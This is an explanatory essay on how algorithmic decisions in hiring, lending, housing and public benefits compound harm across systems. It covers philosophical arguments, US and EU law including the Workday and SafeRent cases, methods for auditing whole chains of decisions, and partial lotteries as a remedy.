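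Hellman accepts that other reasons can outweigh this one. In hiring and lending, it may help only people who fall just short of the usual standard. Hellman thinks it should prevail in Amy's case, but an insurer that charged abuse victims the ordinary rate would have to raise everyone else's premiums slightly, and might lose customers to rivals that didn't. It may therefore take a law to make all insurers charge victims the ordinary rate. According to an article Hellman cites, 42 US states had banned at least some insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

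The principle fits carry-over well when the chain starts with a wrong, such as an unproven fraud label in the Dutch benefits affair. It is harder to apply when the chain starts with an honest mistake. A borrower whose bank misreports a payment through a clerical error has arguably suffered a misfortune rather than an injustice. Hellman is open to a similar duty for misfortunes but does not defend one. Such a duty would count against many ordinary decisions, since most people with poor credit or few skills have had some bad luck.

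Long causal chains also make the argument harder to apply, because it requires the decision-maker to act on the injustice or its immediate effects. A landlord who sees only a tenant score is several steps away from whatever lowered it. Hellman says a reasonable belief about the cause is enough, though the moral reason weakens as the belief becomes less likely to be true.

### What the critics would put in its place

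Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, doubts that the history of a disadvantage matters in this way. Suppose a state refuses a prisoner early release because a personality test indicates he is prone to violence, and he is prone to violence because someone abused him as a child. The test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse, so the state is not exploiting the abuse. Eidelson thinks the state owes this prisoner what it owes anyone who is equally badly off, equally responsible for his situation and equally dangerous.

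Eidelson suggests two other explanations for why the insurer's treatment of Amy seems wrong. One is that we should avoid making life worse for people who are already badly off through no fault of their own, whatever the cause. The other is that an insurer that treats domestic abuse as one more pricing variable can seem to accept the abuse. Once he accounts for these concerns, he finds nothing left for Hellman's principle to explain. Hellman replied that their intuitions may differ.

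In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, Lippert-Rasmussen also prefers a simpler duty not to cause additional harm to people who are already unjustly worse off. In *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, Lippert-Rasmussen adds that decisions made with algorithms would rarely violate some versions of Hellman's principle.

The critics' version may be more useful for someone whom many systems reject. It doesn't require her rejections to share a cause or begin with a wrong, as long as they add to the burdens of a person who already has too many. But Eidelson gives this concern only a modest role in discrimination law. An employer that wanted to help the worst off might do more good by hiring as usual and giving away the money it saved.

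Eidelson's own main objection is to what he calls patterned inequality. When race or sex correlates with income and opportunity, people start to use it as a shortcut for judging strangers, and those who expect bad treatment have less reason to invest in skills. Accurate predictions tend to reproduce the pattern, and Eidelson would object to that even if the pattern had arisen innocently. But his objection depends on results. If a bank relaxed its criteria and many of the new borrowers defaulted, the inequality could get worse, as it did in some of the lending models described earlier.

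Patterned inequality harms society rather than wronging the rejected applicant personally. People whom every firm rejects therefore have no complaint based on it if they come evenly from every group.

### A pointless rule that everyone uses

Creel and Hellman's argument in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* does cover such people. They argue that an arbitrary decision usually doesn't wrong the person it affects. Suppose a résumé screen marks down anyone who uses a two-column layout, for no good reason. If one employer uses the screen, an applicant misses out on one job and can apply elsewhere. But if every employer in her field uses it, or uses different models trained on the same data, her choice of layout shuts her out of the field. Creel and Hellman locate the wrong in this broad exclusion. They use the term "algorithmic leviathan" for a system that makes uniform judgements across a large part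 of a sector.

This argument holds without malice, an earlier injustice or a gap between groups, but only if exclusion happens on a large scale, which may be uncommon. Every applicant in the pymetrics experiment passed some of the models, although some people may still have failed every screen for the jobs they wanted.

It also leaves unclear who is at fault. An employer that did nothing wrong when it bought a screening tool could become part of a wrong because its competitors later bought the same tool.

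Creel develops the argument in an unpublished paper that Hedden and Raghavan discuss. She uses contractualism, a moral theory associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, under which an arrangement is justified only if no one could reasonably reject the principles behind it. Creel argues that people whom every screen excludes could reasonably reject a system of shared screens if a cheap, workable alternative would reduce such exclusion without just shifting it to others. Her preferred alternative is for individual firms to add some randomness to their decisions.

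The condition about moving the exclusion matters because, with a fixed number of jobs, anyone the alternative helps into work takes someone else's place. Creel therefore focuses on chances. On her account, applicants have had a chance at a job only if their score guarantees that a human will consider them, and less uniform screening gives more people that chance.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sports team that misses the playoffs still began the season with a chance of winning the championship. Similarly, an applicant had a chance before the screen rejected her, for instance while she was preparing her application.

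Hedden and Raghavan then consider the chance of getting the job itself. A fixed shared ranking seems to give each candidate a chance of either 0 or 1, while a mixture of algorithms gives many people something in between, at least if nobody can predict the order in which firms will hire. A shared algorithm can also include randomness, so the contrast is not as sharp as it looks. The philosopher John Broome holds that people with equal claims to something indivisible should have equal chances of getting it, and that people with unequal claims should have chances in proportion to those claims. Hedden and Raghavan doubt the second part and suggest that fairness may simply require giving the job to the person with the strongest claim.

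Even if Broome is right, they argue, intermediate chances are not always fairer. Suppose two candidates should have 90% and 10% chances of getting a job. A ranking that is certain to give the job to the stronger candidate is 10 percentage points away from the ideal for each of them, while a coin toss is 40 points away.

This example assumes that the ranking favours the stronger candidate. If it favours the weaker one, each candidate's chance is 90 percentage points from the ideal, so the ranking has to be right more than 62.5% of the time to be closer to the ideal than the coin toss on average. People who object to shared screens mostly worry about the cases in which the screens are wrong.

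A shared algorithm might also leave the same people out of work year after year, but Hedden and Raghavan show that different algorithms can do this too. Suppose Firm 1 ranks three candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C. If both rankings reverse the following year, the firms hire C and A, and B misses out again. With one shared ranking, A would have lost her job after the reversal and C would have gained one. The example shows that using different algorithms does not guarantee turnover, but it does not show which arrangement would produce more long-term unemployment in practice.

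The debate about chances matters less for public benefits. Someone who meets the legal conditions for a benefit is entitled to it, and even a lottery with good odds would not give them what they are owed.

### Harms that nobody causes alone

In a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither person made a difference to whether he died, yet it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

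This structure can arise when people must pass every stage of a process. Suppose a landlord requires a credit check and a tenant check from different vendors, and both vendors wrongly fail the same applicant. Each vendor can truthfully say that the applicant would have lost the flat even without its own error, but on Parfit's view this excuses neither of them.

Someone who needs only one acceptance is in a different position. If five lenders wrongly refuse a good borrower, each refusal makes a difference, because any of the five could have ended her exclusion by lending to her. But each lender can ask why it should have been the one to take her on.

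Another of Parfit's cases involves a thousand torturers, each of whom increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to notice. The torturers know what the others are doing, and Parfit's fuller principle applies only to people who know that enough others will act the same way. A lender often doesn't know how other lenders judged an applicant. A company has less of an excuse if it knows that most of its industry uses the same vendor.

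Political theorists call a related difficulty the problem of many hands. Dennis Thompson wrote in 1980 that it is hard to identify who is responsible when many officials contribute to a government's decisions. He argued for judging each official by their own contribution, instead of blaming only the person at the top or everyone collectively. The Dutch benefits affair fits this description, but it had a government at the top that could resign, whereas an employer, a bank and a landlord have no common superior.

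In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Iris Marion Young considers a case with no obvious wrongdoer. Sandy, a single mother, has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. She needs to live near her job or own a car, and after paying for a car she cannot afford the deposit on a new flat. Everyone she deals with follows normal rules, yet she faces homelessness. Young calls this structural injustice and argues that people who help produce it through ordinary, acceptable actions are not to blame for it but share a responsibility to work together to change it. Those with more power to change it have more responsibility.

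Applied to automated decisions, this would put most of the responsibility on large vendors, credit bureaus and regulators, and very little on a landlord with one flat to let. In the pure cases, this is more plausible than singling out a guilty party. But organisations can easily ignore a responsibility that everyone shares, and a rejected applicant can't sue anyone for failing to meet it.

### One employer and one practice

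US discrimination law allows some claims without proof of bad intent. Under Title VII, a worker can challenge an employer's practice because of its disparate impact on a protected group. She must identify a particular practice and show that it causes the impact. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, she can win if the employer refuses to adopt an equally useful alternative that does less harm.

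In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court considered a promotion process that had an unfair stage but a favourable overall result. A Connecticut state agency required employees to pass a written test before it would consider them for permanent promotion to supervisor.

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate divided by White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 | |
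| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) | 1.70 |

The state argued that the final figures favoured Black candidates. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this did not excuse the test. It reasoned that Title VII protects each individual's opportunity to compete, and that an employee who failed an unjustified test gained nothing from a colleague's promotion. The dissenting justices objected that the claim relied on group figures, so the Court should not have ignored the group's final result.

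Under *Teal*, an employer might have to justify both stages of a sensible process like the one in Blum and colleagues' example, where each stage favoured one group but the overall result was fair.

The opposite problem arises when every stage passes but the total fails, as with the three screens that each had an impact ratio of 0.85. The EEOC guidelines start with the total, but the statute generally requires a worker to show that each practice she challenges has a disparate impact. In 1991 Congress added an exception that lets her challenge an employer's whole process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. A score that blends hundreds of inputs might qualify, but three tests with separate pass marks probably would not.

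All of these rules concern a single employer's process. Different statutes cover lenders and landlords, and none of these laws holds anyone responsible for harm that adds up across organisations. If every system rejects someone for reasons unrelated to race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic, that person usually has no discrimination claim.

These limits show in the 15 US enforcement actions over algorithmic discrimination that Chien and colleagues collected, which include cases against Meta, Allstate and State Farm. In the Allstate case, which was settled, customers alleged that the insurer's use of credit scoring led it to overcharge minority applicants. The alleged overcharging was a form of carry-over, and as in the SafeRent case, the plaintiffs sued the company that used the credit data, not the lenders whose reports had shaped it.

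### Can a vendor answer for all its customers?

A vendor that serves many employers is the nearest thing to a defendant for the combined harm. *Mobley v. Workday* is the main test of how far such a vendor is liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023. He alleged that companies using Workday's software had rejected him for more than 100 positions, often within minutes (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

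Mobley argues that Workday was the employers' agent, not his prospective employer, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on that basis. She reasoned that the employers had allegedly delegated a traditional part of hiring to Workday, and that employers could otherwise escape the law by outsourcing their decisions.

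In May 2025, Lin let applicants aged 40 and over join a collective action about age discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that she found sufficient allegations of a "unified policy" of using Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. The decision is important for addressing repeated rejection because it allows a court to consider rejections by many employers as one pattern. However, the certification was preliminary and the standard for granting it was low.

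In June 2026, Lin ruled for the plaintiffs on most of the disputed points. She held that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants and jobs outside the state because Workday had allegedly directed the conduct from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software uses indirect signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. The plaintiffs' amended complaint had also mentioned medical leave, according to HR Dive (2026). If the disability claim succeeds, it could limit the carry-over through résumé gaps.

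The age claim is less secure. Mealey's *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (2026) describes an April dispute over whether an appeals court should immediately review the viability of the disparate-impact claim under the age discrimination statute.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin not to certify the proposed classes for race, sex, age and disability, and to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

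Workday is arguing, in effect, that its customers do not share a system. If so, the legal case is weaker, and the software is less likely to have caused the same people to fail everywhere. The company adds that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The pymetrics study had no such comparison, but Workday's comparison is weak evidence because people who join a lawsuit about rejection will probably report rejections from every kind of employer.

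Even if the plaintiffs won every claim, the result would address only one way that harm compounds. Workday might be held liable for discrimination its software causes across its customers, but not for similar mistakes made by a rival's product. The claims also concern protected groups, so they would not help someone whom the software repeatedly misjudged for reasons unrelated to membership in such a group.

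Courts have disagreed about who makes the decision when a landlord relies on a tenant-screening company. In July 2023, a federal court in Massachusetts let the main discrimination claims against SafeRent proceed, because housing law is not limited to landlords and the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that the score effectively determined who got a flat. The case settled before a trial could test those claims. Earlier that month, a federal court in Connecticut had ruled after a trial that the same company, under its former name of CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, was not liable under housing law for a refusal based on a criminal record. The court found that the landlord had chosen which records would count and had made the decision.

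A vendor's liability may therefore depend on how much of the decision it leaves to its customers. This gives vendors a reason to formally leave the final decision to the customer, even if customers nearly always follow the system's recommendation.

The EU's highest court has narrowed that defence in data protection law. The German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and lenders made the decisions. In December 2023, the court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Otherwise, an applicant could be unable to get an explanation from either company, because the lender cannot explain the score and the agency has officially made no decision.

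### Disparate impact and the AI Act

The US government has been moving away from disparate-impact claims. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, sets a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible, on the grounds that it pushes employers to consider race in order to avoid lawsuits. The order directs agencies to give such cases low priority and the Attorney General to start repealing the relevant regulations for organisations that receive federal funds. The EEOC then told its staff to close, by the end of September 2025, pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact, and the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact regulations that December.

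Private lawsuits can continue, but a rejected applicant can seldom demand records from several companies, as a federal agency can. The order does not address harm that builds up across organisations, and it makes federal action against even a single employer's practice less likely.

The EU's AI Act relies more on duties that apply before anyone is harmed. Systems that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or determine eligibility for public benefits are classed as high-risk, and their providers must manage risks, check training data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027.

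Most of the Act's duties apply to one system at a time, with two partial exceptions. If a system continues to learn after its release, the provider has to limit the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs, which covers some feedback loops. Providers also have to monitor their systems after release and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems. This could cover a hiring screen that passes its scores to another vendor's interview tool. It is less likely to cover five hiring screens that reject the same person without exchanging any data, and the Act does not require anyone to count such people.

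Public bodies, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring, must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. Private employers generally do not have this duty. The assessment covers the organisation's own use of the system, not what happens to the same people elsewhere.

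## How can a whole chain of systems be audited?

Most audits examine one system at a time. An audit of the whole chain could use a table with a row for each person and a column for each system, with every wrong decision marked. Toups and colleagues call this a failure matrix. An auditor of a single system has only one column, which is enough to calculate an error rate or compare groups, but not to identify people whom every system fails. In a pipeline, the later columns have no entries for people whom the first stage rejected.

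An audit of compounding harm has to follow people rather than systems, and measure an outcome that matters to them, such as whether they found a job or a flat.

### A procedure in six steps

The methods that researchers have used so far suggest the following procedure.

1. Map the systems that a person meets and the data that pass between them. Include human decisions, and try to find out which vendor, training data and underlying model each automated system uses.
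2. Choose the final outcome before looking at any results. For a tenant with a housing voucher, it might be a signed lease before the voucher expires.
3. Link each person's decisions across all the systems, and keep the people who dropped out early.
4. Calculate the impact ratio for each stage and for the whole chain.
5. Count the people whom every system failed, and compare the number with a baseline chosen in advance.
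6. Run the same people through the chain again with one stage changed, to see which stage makes the most difference.

In a pipeline, the fourth step can show where a gap arises. If each stage's selection rate covers only the people who reached that stage, and the comparison group stays the same throughout, the stage ratios multiply exactly to the ratio for the whole chain, even if the stages aren't independent. For example, ratios of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.90 give about 0.60, and most of that gap comes from the second stage. When people need only one acceptance, the separate ratios don't determine the overall ratio, so the auditor has to count how many people in each group received at least one.

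For the fifth step, the auditor could use both the independence baseline and a null model that allows for real differences between applicants, since the two can produce very different results. Knowing which rejections were mistakes also helps. Sarah Bana, a co-author of the pymetrics study, told HR Dive that employers should ideally let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they fare.

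The sixth step is easy when software always gives the same answer to the same input, as in the pymetrics replay. Stages that involve human judgement usually require an experiment.

### Who benefits when one system improves?

Toups and colleagues introduced the term "ecosystem-level analysis" for studying all the systems a person might encounter, and tested the approach on commercial products. They used HAPI, an archive of predictions from nine systems made by companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Three systems judged whether reviews were positive, three identified emotions in faces, and three recognised spoken commands. The archive covers 11 datasets and the years 2020 to 2022.

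On one set of 2,000 recordings of spoken digits, the three systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings (0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472). All three actually failed on 12.9%. In all 11 datasets, shared failures were more common than independent errors would produce.

The researchers then asked whether improving one system helps with the cases that all of them get wrong. Amazon's system made 303 fewer errors on a set of 12,000 reviews in 2021 than in 2020. Among the reviews that both competing systems misjudged, it corrected 78 mistakes but made 78 new ones, so the number of reviews that all three misjudged stayed the same.

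The same pattern appeared, less extremely, in other cases. Toups and colleagues examined which mistakes a system corrected whenever its accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point. On average, only 10% of the corrections were in cases where both other systems had failed, although such cases made up 27% of the mistakes the system could have corrected. A developer can therefore report a real improvement in accuracy while doing little for the people its competitors also fail.

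Some cases may be hard for any system, and Toups and colleagues found some evidence of this. In one dataset, where ten people had labelled each face, the systems were more likely to fail together on faces that the people disagreed about. But all the systems also failed on some faces that nearly everyone labelled the same way. In a simple model, difficulty alone would explain the results only if about a quarter of cases were roughly 3.5 times as error-prone as average. The researchers consider this extreme, and add that the cause makes no difference to a person whom every system fails.

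The errors were on test items, so nobody lost a job or a loan because of them. In Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), Toups said that the team did not know what training data the companies had used or where customers were using the systems. The products are also several years old.

The second part of the study examined a task with more serious consequences, in which two models and two dermatologists had judged whether 656 photographs of skin showed malignant growths. The dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than the models', but only the models' overlap varied with skin tone. For the darkest skin, both models failed on the same photograph 8.2 percentage points more often than the baseline predicted, and for the lightest, 1.5 points less often. A patient with dark skin would therefore have less reason to expect a second model to catch the first one's mistake.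 The comparison is small, but auditors could not have made it by measuring each model's accuracy separately.

Bommasani and colleagues later applied the same measures to real decisions in their pymetrics study.

### When the last decision-maker treats everyone alike

Carry-over is harder to detect, because the final decision may be even-handed. Suppose 100 equally capable people from each of two groups look for a first job, and employers hire 60 from group A but only 30 from group B. All 200 then apply to a second employer, which interviews 50% of applicants with experience and 20% of those without, whatever their group. It interviews 38 people from group A (30 with experience and 8 without) and 29 from group B (15 and 14). The impact ratio is 0.76, yet an auditor who compared applicants with equal files would find no difference in treatment.

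*Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2024) defines total, direct and systemic discrimination. Total discrimination is the gap between people from different groups who were equally qualified at a chosen starting point. Direct discrimination occurs when a decision-maker treats people from different groups differently even though their files are the same. Systemic discrimination is the part of the gap that arises because direct discrimination in other decisions made the files different. In the example, total discrimination is 9 percentage points, and all of it is systemic.

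Suppose the second employer also discriminates directly, by interviewing only 40% of the experienced applicants from group B. It then interviews 26 people from the group, and the total gap is 12 points. The auditor can rerun group B through the chain, correcting different stages each time.

| Correction | Group B interviewed | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 12 points |
| Second employer uses the same rule for both groups | 29 | 9 points |
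| First employers hire 60 people from group B | 32 | 6 points |
| Both | 38 | 0 points |

Correcting only the first stage closes 6 points of the gap, while correcting only the second closes 3, even though the second employer is the one an auditor would catch. The last 3 points close only when both stages are corrected, so the total can be divided in more than one way. The systemic part is 9 points if the auditor applies the second employer's rule for group A to everyone, and 6 if the auditor applies its rule for group B to everyone. Bohren and colleagues allow both versions.

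The result of an audit also depends on where the auditor starts. In one example, a doctor recommends cancer screening after reading a nurse's notes. Given identical notes, the doctor recommends screening slightly more often for Black patients than for White ones, so an audit that starts with the notes would find discrimination against White patients. But the nurse describes White patients' family histories in more serious terms. An audit that starts with what patients tell the nurse would therefore find discrimination against Black patients, because White patients with identical histories are more likely to get a recommendation.

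After complaints that the Apple Card discriminated against women, New York's financial regulator investigated and found no unlawful discrimination. According to Chien and colleagues, the bank could explain every decision that drew a complaint by factors such as credit score, debt and missed payments. That is good evidence about the bank's own conduct, but it doesn't show whether earlier decisions had unfairly lowered anyone's credit score.

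### Two experiments on carry-over

Bohren and colleagues measure both kinds of discrimination with what they call an iterated audit. An ordinary audit experiment, such as the one by Kline and colleagues, only compares responses to matching applications. An iterated audit also measures how discrimination at an earlier stage changes the application.

In one experiment, researchers sent about 1,000 invented applications to car companies, an industry where Kline and colleagues had found especially large racial gaps. Among applicants with no experience, employers called back 25.6% of those with distinctively White names and 13.2% of those with distinctively Black names. Among those with one previous job, the figures were 31% and 27%. Someone who tested only experienced applicants would see a fairly small gap and miss the difficulty of getting that experience.

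How much this difficulty matters depends on how many jobs there are. In a survey of hiring managers, about 55% of calls to inexperienced applicants led to an offer. If applications are treated as independent, these figures imply that a White applicant who tries eight firms has a 70% chance of getting a first job, compared with 45% for a Black applicant. With only one firm, the chances are 14% and 7%, and with 40 firms they are almost 100% and 95%. The gap in experience is therefore largest in medium-sized job markets. With eight local openings, which was the median, nearly half of the total discrimination in the second round was systemic.

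That share is an estimate, because no applicant went from a first job to a second. The evidence that experience narrows the racial gap was also only marginally significant.

The other experiment traced a language model's output through to a human decision. The researchers had the model write recommendation letters for science and technology jobs from résumés that were identical except for a male or female name. The letters differed in how they described the candidates' independence and leadership. For example, one man "independently spearheaded projects", while a woman "reliably developed and maintained" software.

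296 hiring managers each rated four candidates. Women with letters written for women scored 0.29 standard deviations lower on likelihood of being hired than men with letters written for men, and managers also proposed lower wages for them. But when women had the men's letters, with only the names and pronouns changed, there was no significant difference. Nearly all the discrimination came from the letters, so a test of the managers alone would have found no significant discrimination.

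Telling the last decision-maker about earlier bias may not be enough to correct for it. In an experiment from an earlier version of the paper, Bohren and colleagues told managers that discrimination had left Black applicants with less work experience. The managers still rated Black applicants lower, and most of the gap was systemic.

Other researchers have since applied the same division to real records. Baron and colleagues used it to study how racial discrimination passes through the stages of Michigan's child welfare system. Gawai and Foltz studied academics' incomes and attributed 67% of a gap by country of birth to systemic discrimination.

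### What New York's bias audits leave out

New York City has the best-known law requiring audits of hiring software. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, an employer may use certain automated tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary showing selection rates and impact ratios by race and sex, but the law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool can't fail the audit.

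For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year looking for these summaries and found 116 audits in 44 reports. Just over half of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8, but the information missing from the figures is a more serious problem.

An auditor may pool data from many employers and jobs that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit containing little or none of its own data. Several reports on HireVue tools, posted by companies such as JetBlue and Pfizer, appeared to include results from the same analyses. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's own example seems to merge all the data, which can hide adverse impact in individual positions, as it did in pymetrics' pooled figures. Bana told HR Dive that buyers tend to take an audit's findings at face value.

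For tools that produce scores, the audit reports how many people in each group scored above the median. This may be of little use in judging an employer that interviews only the top tenth, since two groups can have equal shares above the median but very different shares in the top tenth.

Some audits used artificial test data, which the law allows when there are too few real records. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results provided no information about the tool.

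Missing data caused more widespread uncertainty, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could shift a group's selection rate. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants passed, and another *x* applicants are of unknown race, the group's true rate could be anywhere from *s* / (*n* + *x*) to (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*). Suppose 50 of 100 known Black applicants passed, another 100 applicants gave no race, and the highest rate for any group was 55%. The reported impact ratio would be 0.91, but the true one could be as low as 0.45 if all the unknown applicants were Black and none passed.

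On this worst-case assumption, 70% of the ratios could really be below 0.8. The assumption is unlikely to hold, since the missing applicants won't all belong to one group. If they had the same racial mix as the known applicants, 28% of the ratios could be below 0.8.

Even a perfect audit under this law would cover only one tool. An applicant might go through a résumé screen, a game and a video interview from three vendors, and the law doesn't require anyone to calculate the combined ratio across all three.

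### Do employers comply?

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law doesn't cover all such software. Of the 25 audit reports the researchers found for 2023, only 13 had a counterpart for 2024.

It is hard to tell how many of the missing audits are violations, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. A company with no audit may be breaking the law or may have concluded that it doesn't apply. *Null Compliance* (2024), named for this situation, finds that the audits are of limited use to job seekers because they are hard to find and understand. The published results could also look better than they should if companies with poor results decide that their tools aren't covered. *Auditing Work* (2024),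 based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law has failed to create an effective auditing regime.

The state comptroller reached a similar view in December 2025, calling the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a comptroller's newsletter that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. The city has since promised improvements, according to the title of DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

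### Why the records are hard to join

An audit that followed people across organisations would face further obstacles, starting with identifying the systems involved. Companies often don't tell people that software assessed them, and public bodies may not have a full list of their own tools. According to City & State (2026), New York City relies on its agencies to report which AI systems they use.

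Audits are also difficult because organisations rarely share an identifier for the same person. Large US employers send the EEOC annual figures on the race and sex of their staff, but these are anonymous totals, so the commission can't use them to find someone whom five employers rejected. A hiring vendor can link one applicant's results across its customers, which is why Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to get vendors' data. But the vendor has no record of the same person's loan or flat applications.

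Data on race are missing in lending too. US law prohibits lenders from considering race in credit decisions, and many don't record it. Mortgages are an exception, because lenders have to report data on their applicants, including race. Researchers at the national credit union regulator used those public data to study racial gaps in lending, and applicants suing Navy Federal Credit Union later cited the research.

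If nobody recorded race, auditors can estimate it from a person's surname and address. Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are White, and a Black person is three times as likely as a White person to live in her neighbourhood. The odds that she is Black are then 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, or 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. The method works better for groups than for individuals, and it can distort an audit of lending or housing. If lenders treat people differently by neighbourhood, the address affects both the decision and the estimate of race, so errors in the estimate won't simply cancel out.

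Trade secrets make it hard to rerun a chain with one stage changed. SafeRent, for example, did not disclose how it weighted credit records and evictions. Regulators and courts can demand such information, but Chien and colleagues report that companies often supply incomplete or inconsistent records, either because they kept poor documentation or because they are withholding information. An auditor may also need an old version of a model that the company no longer has.

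Privacy is a stronger reason for caution. A file that joined someone's job applications, loans, tenancies and benefits would be very useful for an audit, but a landlord or lender might also want to buy it. Organisations could replace names with a shared code before handing over their records, although a detailed enough history can still identify a person. Where even anonymous linking is too risky, Bommasani and colleagues suggest watching for indirect signs in labour surveys, such as longer job searches. These surveys might show that more people were out of work for a long time, but not whether the same software had rejected them.

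Researchers can sometimes avoid these obstacles if a company cooperates, as pymetrics did. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their critical findings will discourage other vendors from cooperating, so they suggest that legislators consider requiring companies to give researchers access. The EU already requires this of online platforms with at least 45 million EU users.

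## What can stop the harm from building up?

An audit can identify the people whom every system fails, but someone still has to change the systems. Within a pipeline, one firm can often do this alone, for example by choosing a screen that complements the manager's judgement. A web platform can use RandomizeThenClassify to stop advertisers from crowding each other out. Shared errors and carry-over are harder to fix, because the applicants who would benefit would rarely be the ones paying for the changes.

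### A lottery near the threshold

If many employers use the same screen, some randomness in each employer's decisions keeps the screen's mistakes from falling on the same people every time. Creel and Hellman propose keeping several models that perform about equally well and picking one at random for each decision. In their example, ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One model accepts all ten except Juan, and another accepts all ten except Alice. If every employer uses the first model, they all reject Juan. If five employers each toss a coin to choose between the models, they lose no accuracy, and Juan and Alice each have only a 1 in 32 chance of being rejected by all five.

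This works only if equally good models make different mistakes. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which Creel co-wrote, found that they often don't. The researchers simulated a hospital choosing which of 1,000 patients to enrol in a care programme. They used four methods, such as retraining on different samples of the data, to produce hundreds of models with almost the same accuracy. Any two models made the same decision about a patient roughly 95% of the time. Depending on the method, 10% to 30% of the patients who qualified were not selected by any model, so choosing a model at random would never have helped them.

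Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, recommend randomising the decisions themselves. In their partial lottery, an employer with 1,000 applicants and 250 interview slots might give 125 slots to the applicants with the highest scores. The next 250 applicants enter a lottery for the other 125 slots, with better odds for higher scores, and the rest get no interview. The lottery is limited to applicants with middling scores because the philosopher Brad Hooker objected to lotteries that include everyone. In a version of his objection, a patient with a 1% chance of survival could win a kidney over a patient with a 99% chance.

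If five employers share the same scores and use no lottery, the same 250 people get all the interviews and 750 get none. If each employer runs its own lottery, giving everyone in the middle group even odds, about eight of the 250 people in that group miss out every time (0.5⁵ is about 3%). The number with no interviews falls to about 633. The lotteries don't help the 625 people below the middle group, some of whom the screen may have scored far too low. If a vendor drew one lottery and reused the result for every employer, 750 people would still get no interviews.

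To measure the loss of accuracy, Jain and colleagues used Swiss records to predict which unemployed people would still be out of work after a year. Of the quarter with the highest predicted risk, about 63% were still unemployed. A lottery like the one above lowered this figure by 0.8 percentage points. The loss was probably small because the predictions were weak, so people just above and just below the threshold did not differ much.

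A second design randomized the decisions that were least certain. The researchers trained 11 models, each on half the data. People whom all 11 ranked in the top quarter got a place, and the rest entered a lottery weighted by how many models had ranked them there. With one type of model, the lottery filled about a third of the places and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 for a lottery of the same size near the threshold. In separate simulations with more than two decision-makers, a partial lottery that lowered accuracy by 2 points cut systemic rejection by over 20%.

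Research funders such as the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation already run lotteries among all proposals that meet a minimum standard, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). A weak proposal can then beat one that is clearly stronger. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) describes a three-band version, in which the best proposals are funded automatically and only the middle band enters the draw. A tiny difference in score can still decide whether a proposal enters the draw, so the paper suggests making the odds rise gradually with the score. But a main purpose of these lotteries is to save panels from arguing over small differences in quality, so their use is better evidence that lotteries are practical than that lotteries reduce repeated rejection.

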